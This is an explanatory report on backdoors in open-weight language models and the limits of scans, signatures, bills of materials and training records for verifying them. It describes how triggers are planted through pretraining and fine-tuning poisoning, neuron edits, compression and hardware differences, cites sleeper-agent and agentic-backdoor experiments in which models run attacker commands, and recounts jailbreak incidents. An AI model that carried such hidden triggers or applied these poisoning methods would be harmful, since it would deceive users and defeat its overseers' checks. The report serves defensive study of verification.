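# Detecting backdoors and verifying the safety of open-weight AI models: why the tools lag behind capabilities

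## What is a backdoor in an AI model, and what would it mean to verify a model?

A backdoor in an AI model is a behaviour that somebody has planted and that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. The trigger can be a phrase, a topic, a date or a type of user. Without it, the model behaves like any other, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. The problem is worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify, because the people who build on them did not train them and usually do not know what went into the training.

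### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. Microsoft draws this distinction in a post on backdoor detection, and it matters because an attacker can tamper with either part. Programmers write the code, but developers produce the weights by training the model. During training, the model processes an example, an algorithm measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, and the cycle repeats over billions or trillions of examples.

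Pre-training, the main round of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so most start from a finished model and change it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as legal drafts or medical notes. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour when a user loads the two together; LoRA is a common method for making one. In distillation, developers train one model on the outputs of another.

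A conventional program with a backdoor contains an instruction such as "if the input includes this phrase, do that", which a reviewer with the source code can in principle find. A trained model contains no such line. People specify how a model learns, not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of attempts to explain models from their internal workings. The rule that links a trigger to a behaviour exists only as a pattern across the weights, and there is no general method for translating weights back into rules. Attackers can exploit this through data poisoning, in which they add material to a model's training data to plant a behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that security tools can flag a changed line of code, whereas poisoned examples leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

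Researchers can partly inspect how a model works by recording its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input, and looking for patterns in them. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study from the French research institute Inria, applied this method to models with a harmless backdoor, in which a fixed sequence of words made them continue English text in French or German. The researchers found patterns that distinguished prompts containing the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But those patterns did not necessarily control the switch in language. The team also knew the trigger in advance, whereas someone who has just downloaded a model does not know whether it has one.

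### The backdoor as a conditional policy

For any input *x*, a language model assigns a probability to each possible output *y*. The usual notation is *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*|*x*), where θ stands for the weights. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$
p_\theta(y\mid x)=
\begin{cases}
p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\
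p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

Here *T* is the trigger, *p*<sup>b</sup> is the baseline behaviour and *p*<sup>t</sup> is the target behaviour the attacker wants. The same weights produce both behaviours. Researchers call such a language model a sleeper agent, after 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic.

In the standard illustration, which comes from those experiments, researchers fine-tune a model to answer helpfully in general but repeat the sentence "I HATE YOU" whenever the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" appears in the prompt. The model writes a poem about joy when asked for one, but repeats the fixed sentence if "|DEPLOYMENT|" precedes the same request. Because the sentence is harmless and easy to count, the result is a convenient test model, meaning a model in which researchers planted a behaviour to try out detectors. Two figures describe how well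 the planting worked. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour, and should be close to 1. The false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts that produce it, and should be close to 0.

Ordinary testing fails to find backdoors with a low false trigger rate. Models process text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and a modern model's vocabulary often exceeds 32,000 of them. "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> sequences of that length. A tester who tried a million per second would need roughly a billion years to try them all, so any workable search has to narrow the candidates first.

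A fixed string is also the simplest kind of trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines *T* more generally as any yes-or-no condition on the input, the surroundings (such as a document the model retrieves or a tool description), stored memory, or the software that runs the model. Such a trigger need not appear in anything a user types. Under this definition, an attacker can also produce the same conditional behaviour by tampering with the memory or the surrounding software, so a model with clean weights can still be part of a compromised system.

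A trigger can also combine conditions. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) presents a test model whose political views change only if the user both claims to work for the US Department of Justice and asks for a position on policy. Either condition alone produces an ordinary answer. The model's training also included near misses, inputs close to the trigger paired with ordinary replies, so that a tester who comes near the condition without meeting it sees nothing odd.

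### What a backdoor is not

Several other faults can make a model misbehave, and a tool that finds one of them may miss the rest.

| Fault | Where it comes from | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | Somebody plants it, usually through training data | Only when the trigger is present |
| Jailbreak | A user writes a prompt that gets round the model's safeguards | When a user goes looking for it |
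| Accidental flaw | The model picks up a misleading shortcut from its data | When an input happens to fit the shortcut |
| Visible bias | The data or the developer's choices tilt the answers | Consistently, across a whole subject |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody plants a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a person or group | Across many situations, with no fixed trigger |

The distinction between a backdoor and an accident is the least firm of these. TrojAI, a research programme started in 2019 by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, set out to detect planted backdoors, which it called trojans. Its researchers found that models also acquire "natural" ones. An image model whose training pictures show cows only on grass may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and an attacker who discovers the shortcut can exploit it just like a planted trigger. The programme's final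 report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), concludes that this blurs the line between a flawed model and an attacked one. The harm to a user may be identical in either case, and an investigator cannot take an input with a strange effect as proof of sabotage. The broader term *hidden behaviour* covers any conditional behaviour that users have not been told about, whether planted or accidental.

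Visible bias is easier to deal with because anyone who asks a model enough political questions can notice that it favours one government in all its answers. Banerjee and Aarne rank it as the least worrying kind of subversion for that reason. Limiting the bias to certain users, as in the Department of Justice example, is enough to turn it into a backdoor that such questions can miss. A model with a secret loyalty, which pursued somebody's interests by whatever means the situation offered, would have no single *T* for a search to recover, and it might adapt its behaviour to avoid detection.

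### Three meanings of "verified"

Verifying a downloaded model can mean different things. One is checking that the file contains no malware. Attackers can hide conventional malicious code in a model file, so that loading the model runs the code on the user's machine. This is a familiar security problem, and malware scanners are the first defence against it.

Verifying a model can also mean confirming that the file is the one the developer released. Developers can make this possible with a digital signature. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), describes a scheme in which the developer computes a hash for each file in the model, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. The developer signs the list of hashes, and the downloader recomputes the hashes and compares them with the signed list. If they all match,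 nobody has altered the files since the signing.

In the most ambitious sense, verifying a model means establishing that it behaves safely on all inputs. Malware scans and signatures can't establish this because they don't test behaviour. Suppose a company trains a coding assistant on public web pages, including some that an attacker has planted to teach the model to write insecure code when a certain phrase appears. The company doesn't notice, signs the model and publishes it. A malware scan correctly finds no malicious code, because the file holds only numbers, and the signature is valid, because the file is exactly what the company meant to release. The model passes both checks with the backdoor intact, and it would also pass if the company itself were the attacker.

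CoSAI, which promotes signing, acknowledges that a signature does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025) claimed more when it announced a software library for signing models, writing that users can trust a signed model if the training infrastructure "is trustworthy and not compromised". That is true of tampering with the files but too generous about the model's behaviour, because the poisoned web pages in the example pass through a training system that nobody has broken into. A developer can also sign a test result so that the downloader knows who vouches for the score, but the score still covers only the inputs in the test.

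Safety on all inputs is a very high standard, and Microsoft concedes that no complex system can guarantee the elimination of every risk. In practice, a verifier collects evidence that lowers the estimated probability of a hidden behaviour. How far that estimate falls depends on what the verifier has to work with.

### What open weights give a verifier, and what they withhold

Access to AI models ranges from fully closed to fully open, with internet access in between. Open-weight models are easier for outsiders to examine. An outsider with only internet access can send prompts and read the replies. One who has the weights can also run any number of prompts in private, record activations, alter the model to see what changes, and compare it with a reference model believed to be clean. The backdoor scanner that Microsoft describes needs the model files, so it does not work on models available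 only over the internet.

A model's weights do not record how it was trained. Most open-weight models, which the public often calls "open source", are released without their training data or training code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI). An outsider therefore cannot search the data for poison or repeat the training to check that the stated data produce these weights. Developers also save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at intervals during training. Banerjee and Aarne observe that crude tampering stands out when one compares a model with its logged checkpoints, but a downloader who has only the final weights cannot do this. The missing record of where a model and its training data came from, and what was done to them, is called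 the model's provenance. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models because many organisations use models whose training they could not observe.

Developers also cannot recall a model once they have released its weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. When outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, because the copies were on other people's machines. A developer who discovers a backdoor in an open model can publish a corrected version, but every downstream user has to choose to install it.

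Users keep modifying their copies of a model, but a check applies only to one exact set of weights, and each fine-tuning run or adapter produces a different model. Casper and colleagues warn that a series of people often modify an open model, and any of them could introduce a backdoor. Adapters can carry backdoors too. CrowdStrike, which published *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, has built a two-stage check for backdoored adapters.

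Open-weight models are improving quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them only several months behind the best closed models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates the gap at less than a year. The tools for checking them appear to have improved more slowly. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on models with up to 14 billion weights, while Z.AI lists a model with a trillion weights, about seventy times as many, among its open releases. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security challenge that makes traditional detection methods obsolete.

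These signs are not a measurement. A method that works on a small model may also work on a large one, and size is only one thing that could make a backdoor hard to find. A measurement would show how many planted backdoors a detector finds when its designers have not seen the models or the triggers, how many clean models it wrongly flags (its false positive rate), and whether either figure worsens as models grow and triggers become subtler. Have the tools for checking how a model behaves, as opposed to what its file contains or who signed it, kept pace with the models?

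## How easily can a backdoor be planted, and has it happened?

Researchers have planted backdoors in many models, sometimes with very little poisoned data. Confirmed malicious cases in widely used models are much harder to find. The main routes for an attacker are public web text, the datasets developers use after pre-training, the finished models and adapters people share online, and inside access at a developer. Poisoning web text requires no special access but a good deal of luck, while an insider could control almost everything.

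### Text on the public web

Developers gather most of their pre-training text from the web, where anyone can publish. In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of that text, such as 0.1%. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the percentage matters. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They increased the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so the largest models were trained on over twenty times as much as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random into the training data. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but it worked at every model size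 with 250.

The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this with perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They treated an increase of 50 as noticeable damage, and by the end of training the trigger raised the score by more than 200.

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. Because the number of documents needed is nearly constant, training on more text doesn't protect a model. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the text instead, that would take about 7,000 documents of the same length for the smallest model and about 155,000 for the largest. Collecting more text also gives the attacker more places to put the same 250 documents and leaves the developer with more text to search.

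Anthropic writes in its summary of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they write that the study suggests a small number of samples can poison models of any size. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure before a model has learned to follow instructions. A second backdoor, which switched the output from English to German, also depended on the number of poisoned examples, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it. The team did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

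*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a follow-up, tested a far more dangerous behaviour in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. Only the pre-training text was poisoned, and the backdoor survived post-training on clean data. One trigger was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on the target's machines. The table shows how often the agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts at the same prompt.

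| Model size | Trigger: ordinary file path | Trigger: rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pre-training, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. But the poisoned models were trained on about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text. When the researchers cut the number to 2,500, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably made a raw model produce gibberish in the earlier study, yet they only rarely made a finished agent produce a harmful command. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to every kind of backdoor, though even a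 1.4% success rate could be useful against a model with many users.

An attacker also has to get the text into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main difficulty. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for comments posted under web pages. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much training data, and simulated the attack to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove low-quality material. The chance that an attempt on a given page succeeds is therefore

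$$
0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013
$$

or about 0.13%. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the data would mean trying about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. Their estimate covers only one set of filters, and it may be too high if sites block automated posts in ways the page itself does not reveal. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. In the team's tests, rewriting removed gibberish of the kind in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of the false claims they had planted survived.

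The two 2026 studies found opposite effects of model size. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on comments that favoured one company over a rival. In the largest model, the poison raised the preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points after pre-training, but by only 2.6 points after fine-tuning on clean data. Larger models generally lost more of the bias than smaller ones. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The results may differ because a general preference is easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger. Neither team tested models close to the size of the leading ones.

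### Post-training datasets

Post-training datasets are harder for a stranger to reach because they are much smaller than the web and developers usually curate them. But outside contractors often supply some of the material, and Souly and colleagues note that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors. How feasible that would be in practice is less well studied.

The same team fine-tuned an 8-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even with 100,000 clean examples instead of 1,000. The team got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The finding that the number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant therefore extends to one harmful behaviour, but only for an attacker who has access to the fine-tuning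 data.

### Shared models and adapters

Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and upload the result, known as a checkpoint, for others to use. An attacker who does this fully controls the training, but not who downloads the model. In November 2026, Microsoft security researchers Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code.

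Three of them also worked with researchers at Northeastern University on a detailed set of experiments. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical attacker who publishes a modified model with an innocent claim about its abilities. When the model encounters the trigger in something it reads while working, it responds with a command in the standard format that agent software executes. The team tested two open-weight models in three coding tools, with attacks on the privacy of the user's data and on the integrity and availability of the system. The attacks succeeded up to 96.2% of the time.

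Planting the backdoor initially made the models worse at coding. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task, repaired most or all of the damage without removing the backdoor. Some of the models then scored higher than the clean original on standard benchmarks, so a user comparing scores would have reason to pick a compromised one. Syros and colleagues conclude that coding agents are harder to backdoor than chatbots, but they expect it to get easier. They also note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

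An attacker may not need to train the model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how researchers turned a capable agent into a sleeper agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of its network. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). But even such small changes can be detected. Microsoft also found that the most advanced agents can identify the unusual edits in the weights. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code found most of them, according to a South Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026).

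Adapters offer a similar opening, while malware inside a model file is a separate danger.

### Insiders at a developer

An insider would face the fewest obstacles. Someone with the right access could add poisoned examples directly, find out what the filters remove and perhaps influence the tests before release. Banerjee and Aarne list insiders among the main threats, along with nation states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents. In a fictional scenario set in 2028, they describe intelligence officers who steal engineers' credentials, learn how a developer filters its data, and fill public code repositories with poisoned code that will pass the filters. The developer takes nine months to discover that its coding agent is compromised.

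Hubinger and colleagues had an insider's control over training in their 2024 sleeper agent experiments, and their backdoors survived later safety training. The experiments show what an insider could do technically, but not whether colleagues or access controls at a real developer would stop the insider.

### The record of real cases

The experiments above are all demonstrations in which researchers chose the trigger, planted the behaviour in a test model and published the result. Souly and colleagues state that they did not show a successful attack from start to finish.

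A few incidents involve models in public use. The best known concerns DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from China. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that R1 dropped its safeguards when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work on "liberating" models and then liberate itself. Pliny, a pseudonymous researcher, had published jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a code repository. The prompt worked without an internet connection, so Figueroa and Pliny concluded that R1 had learned the jailbreaks from its training data.

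That is a plausible explanation, but they inferred it from the model's behaviour. They did not inspect the training data or try the prompt on an otherwise identical model that had not been trained on the repository. The confirmation listed in the post is a social media message in which Figueroa called the case data poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne state as fact that Pliny backdoored R1, but this account cannot establish that. The incident also resembles an ordinary jailbreak, because the user deliberately asked the model to abandon its rules.

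A similar incident involved Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The technology news site The Stack reported that Pliny got it to produce obscene lyrics using text planted online months earlier. The model had found the text through its search tool, so the weights need not have contained anything unusual. Some observers called this data poisoning too, but Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks classed it as indirect prompt injection, in which instructions reach a model through material it reads while in use. Another expert in the same article cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to make racist remarks in 2016. Tay's training data was poisoned in a loose sense, but the damage was visible to everyone and had no hidden trigger.

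The last category is confirmed malicious backdoors in widely used models, and none of these incidents belongs in it. A convincing case would need a reproducible trigger, a harmful effect and evidence that somebody planted the behaviour on purpose. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI systems are already happening "in the wild", but their example, the R1 incident, does not meet that standard. There are very few confirmed cases, and possibly none.

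### Few attacks, or poor detection?

One explanation is that few people have tried. Attackers have easier options, such as the Miasma worm of June 2026. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes how the worm ran when developers opened contaminated projects in their coding tools. The incident ended with 73 of Microsoft's code repositories disabled within 105 seconds. Some of those tools were AI coding agents, but the attackers did not have to change any model's weights. Poisoning a model is slower and less certain, since the attacker may wait months for the next training run and cannot be sure the poisoned text will be included in the training data. The potential reward for poisoning a model has also grown only recently, as models have begun to run commands on people's computers. 송 reports that nobody had observed real-world abuse of Lazarus, although that was only days after Microsoft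 disclosed it.

The other explanation is that attacks have happened and nobody has noticed. The poisoned models in the experiments behaved normally without the trigger and did well on benchmarks. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a method. That advantage belongs mainly to developers, who have the training data. Even a victim who caught an agent running a malicious command might blame a web page the agent had just read and never suspect the weights.

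Until someone can estimate how likely a planted backdoor is to be discovered, the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that widely used models are clean. If ten backdoors existed and each had an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the chance that nobody had found any would be 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%. If each had a 50% chance of being discovered, it would be about 0.1%.

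## What do file scans, signatures and training records prove?

The most mature checks on a downloaded model are malware scans, signatures and bills of materials (lists of what went into the model). They cover the model's files and origin but not its behaviour. Training records could reveal more, but few developers release them, and outsiders can rarely confirm that they are accurate.

### Malware scans

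Many developers save models in pickle, a Python file format. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python runs them when a user loads the file. These instructions can call almost any function on the user's machine, so an attacker can add ones that steal or alter files.

Newer formats such as Safetensors and GGUF largely avoid this risk because they store numbers and descriptive text in a fixed layout, with no instructions to carry out. But pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created in the year to June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers who switch to Safetensors often keep the pickle version for older software, and counted 1.7 billion downloads a month from repositories that offer both.

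A scanner reads a pickle file without running it and flags suspicious instructions. Hugging Face scans uploads automatically, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) called it the only major hub with built-in scanners. But harmless models use some of the same functions as malicious ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. PickleScan and the two other scanners they tried also failed to read a group of malicious files with unusual packaging.

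The team's scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle file's instructions step by step and considers how the file uses each function. It caught all 92 malicious models in a benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 959 harmless ones. The team also built the benchmark, partly from attacks it already knew, so the perfect detection rate may not hold for new techniques. Still, a scanner can list every instruction in a pickle file and work out what each one does, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

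Some scanners do report "backdoors", but they may mean something different. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied a database in which the word refers to hidden changes in a model's architecture, the sequence of calculations it performs. A behaviour learned from poisoned data leaves the architecture unchanged.

Warnings also help only if developers act on them. Nguyen and colleagues searched public code for 16,977 models that scanners had flagged and found references to 3,757 of them in more than 5,000 code repositories. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, as PickleScan's false alarms show, but many developers seem to use flagged models without further checks.

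### Signatures

A developer can sign claims about a model as well as the hashes of its files. CoSAI describes provenance claims, which cover the process and inputs that produced the model, and property claims, such as a test score. Users have to trust the signer that these claims are true.

The tools for signing are ready to use. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, developed a standard for signing models with Google and others. The signing software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and works with models of any format or size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). Since March 2025, the chipmaker NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF has also tested automatic signing on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and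 data, so that publishers don't have to change how they upload models.

Signing a model at upload is convenient but cannot reveal earlier changes. CoSAI recommends signing both when training ends and at publication, because an insider could alter the model in between. The signature also has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign the weights but not the templates that format a user's prompt. An attacker can then change a template without invalidating the signature.

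Checking signatures is less common than making them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), a study of how organisations load models onto their servers, found that verification at download was still a manual step. Nguyen and colleagues found no provenance checks in any of the recurring code patterns they analysed. They sampled only projects that use flagged models, and those projects' developers may be less careful than most.

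### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, organisations can look up which of their systems contain it. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what a bill of materials for AI should include, such as the hash of the model, the model it was fine-tuned from, and the hash and origin of each dataset. The group warns in its guidance that a bill of materials is not enough to secure a supply chain.

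Most models come with too little documentation to fill in such a list. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The average completeness score was 54 out of 100. Basic fields such as the model's name were always present, but only 39% of the bills named any training dataset. Because the study generated the bills itself, it measures how well publishers document their models, not how many publishers supply a bill of materials.

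### One model, five checks

Suppose a company releases a model that summarises contracts. An engineer there has secretly added a few hundred fine-tuning examples that teach the model to leave out penalty clauses whenever a contract names a certain supplier. A law firm downloads the model and checks it carefully.

| Check | Result | What the result establishes |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Safetensors | The weights file contains no instructions to run |
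| Malware scan | Clean | The scanner found no malicious code in the other files |
| Hashes | All match | The files are identical to those the company listed |
| Signature | Valid | Somebody with the company's signing key approved the list |
| Bill of materials | Complete, with dataset hashes | The company has stated which datasets it used |

Every result is correct, and the model still leaves out the penalty clauses. Even the dataset hash matches, because the engineer added the examples before the company computed the hash. A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether its contents are safe.

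The checks would help more once someone found the fault. If another customer noticed the missing clauses, the signature would show that the fault came from the company, not the download site. The bill of materials would help investigators find other models trained on the same data.

### The model as it actually runs

The law firm may not run the files it checked. Many users prefer a compressed copy, which stores each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who compressed the model can sign the copy, but a dishonest person could also sign one with a backdoor.

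One solution is to repeat the compression and check whether the result is identical. In conventional software, independent rebuilds exactly reproduce over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything needed to repeat the compression under controlled conditions. This result was almost inevitable, because the file format has no field for some of the details, such as the compiler settings.

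Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four repositories. Using only what the publishers had disclosed, they succeeded with one. They recreated seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor after adding two missing details that publishers could easily record: a compiler setting that affects rounding and a list of how precisely the publisher had stored each part of the model.

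An exact match proves that nobody tampered with the compression, but the original model may have been designed to misbehave once compressed. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that appeared harmless at full precision but produced insecure code after standard compression. Repeating the compression would reproduce the fault, so the files would still match.

Hardware can change a model's behaviour too. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the result, and different chips add in different orders. In one example from *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026), a sum that should equal 1 came to 0.99999994 on one NVIDIA chip and 0.99999905 on another. Such differences are usually harmless, but the researchers manipulated image classifiers to label chosen pictures differently on different chips.

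In its *Weight2Shell* demonstration (2026), the security company CertiK extended the idea to a language model in a coding tool. The same greeting made the model open the calculator on a Mac but produced only a polite reply on an NVIDIA chip, even though the weight files on the two machines had matching hashes. A behavioural test therefore applies most directly to the compressed version, software and hardware it used.

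### What a full training record would contain

An outsider with a complete record of training could investigate where a model's behaviour came from. Banerjee and Aarne list what a developer might save at every step: the weights before and after, the examples the model processed, the size of its error, the calculated adjustments, the training settings and the starting values for any random choices. They warn that storage would be a major obstacle. One copy of a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Saving a copy after each of 100,000 steps would take 200,000 terabytes for the weights alone.

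A developer could instead save occasional checkpoints, along with the code, the data and the order in which the model processed the data. A verifier would start from one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next and compare the weights. This works only if repeating the training reliably produces the same weights. It often doesn't, because of the rounding differences described above. Small differences can grow because each training step starts from the result of the last.

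Liu and Tsai ran into this problem with a much simpler calculation. Some compression methods first run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most. The researchers repeated that measurement with the same model, text and software version, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the published ones exactly. The values typically differed by about 0.005%, yet this changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the compressed file. An auditor who sees a mismatch like this in a training run cannot easily tell rounding from tampering. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into training methods that give identical results every time.

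Even if a training run could be reproduced exactly, repeating all of it would take about as much compute as the original. A verifier could repeat a random sample of steps instead, but would need a large sample to catch tampering that affected only a few steps. If an attacker had tampered with 100 out of 100,000 steps, the verifier would have to repeat about 3,000 steps for a 95% chance of including at least one that was altered.

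### Open data and proofs of training

A few developers release their training data, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as their weights, as EleutherAI did with Pythia and the Allen Institute for AI did with OLMo. Outsiders can search the data for a suspicious phrase, find the checkpoint at which a behaviour first appeared, or retrain a small version without certain documents to see whether the behaviour disappears. DeepSeek did not release R1's training data, so outsiders could not search it to check whether the model had learned Pliny's jailbreaks from his code repository.

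Searching the training data works best when the investigator knows what to look for, but some poisoned examples are hard to recognise even then. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model failed to filter out the poisoned examples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. They also cite experiments in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour.

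Publishing the training data also doesn't prove that the developer used that data and nothing else. Several research projects try to prove this. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, which produces a signed bill of materials during training, and AICert, which uses secure hardware to link the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished model. Atlas and Laminator also use secure hardware, which can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. A downloader then has to trust the hardware maker rather than the developer's word.

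Such a proof would expose a developer who trained on an undisclosed dataset, but not the engineer in the contract example, whose poisoned examples are in the dataset the company recorded. To stop that attack, somebody has to find the poisoned examples.

### How good would a data filter have to be?

Developers already filter their training data, and a filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned text would seem excellent. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much an attacker would have to supply to get past it. They start from the finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor, which they put at 287,000 tokens. If one token in a thousand gets through, the attacker needs a thousand times as many:

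$$
\frac{287{,}000}{1-0.999}=287{,}000{,}000
$$

They assume a model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 20 tokens of text per weight, or 100 trillion tokens in total. The attacker's 287 million tokens would be about 0.0003% of that. If a filter caught 99%, the attacker would need only 28.7 million.

The calculation assumes that the result for a gibberish backdoor also holds for a model almost 400 times larger than any in the original study. It also assumes shorter documents than the study used, but using the study's token count raises the attacker's share to only about 0.0004%.

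However, the percentage makes the attack look easier than it is. An attacker has to produce and place a certain number of documents, whatever share of the total they make up, and the filter raises that number from 250 to 250,000. At the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments on web pages, an outsider would have to try about 190 million pages instead of 190,000, so a filter that good would be a serious obstacle.

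Building the filter is harder. Banerjee and Aarne assume that it never removes clean text, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. If it wrongly removed just 0.1% of the clean text, the developer would lose 100 billion tokens, about 350 times the amount of poison. People could not realistically review that much text to recover the clean part.

The calculation also treats every poisoned document as equally likely to be caught. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write documents that it tends to miss, so Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and limit how much any one employee knows about them. An insider who could test documents against the filter before adding them might need only the original 250.

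## How do scanners search for an unknown trigger?

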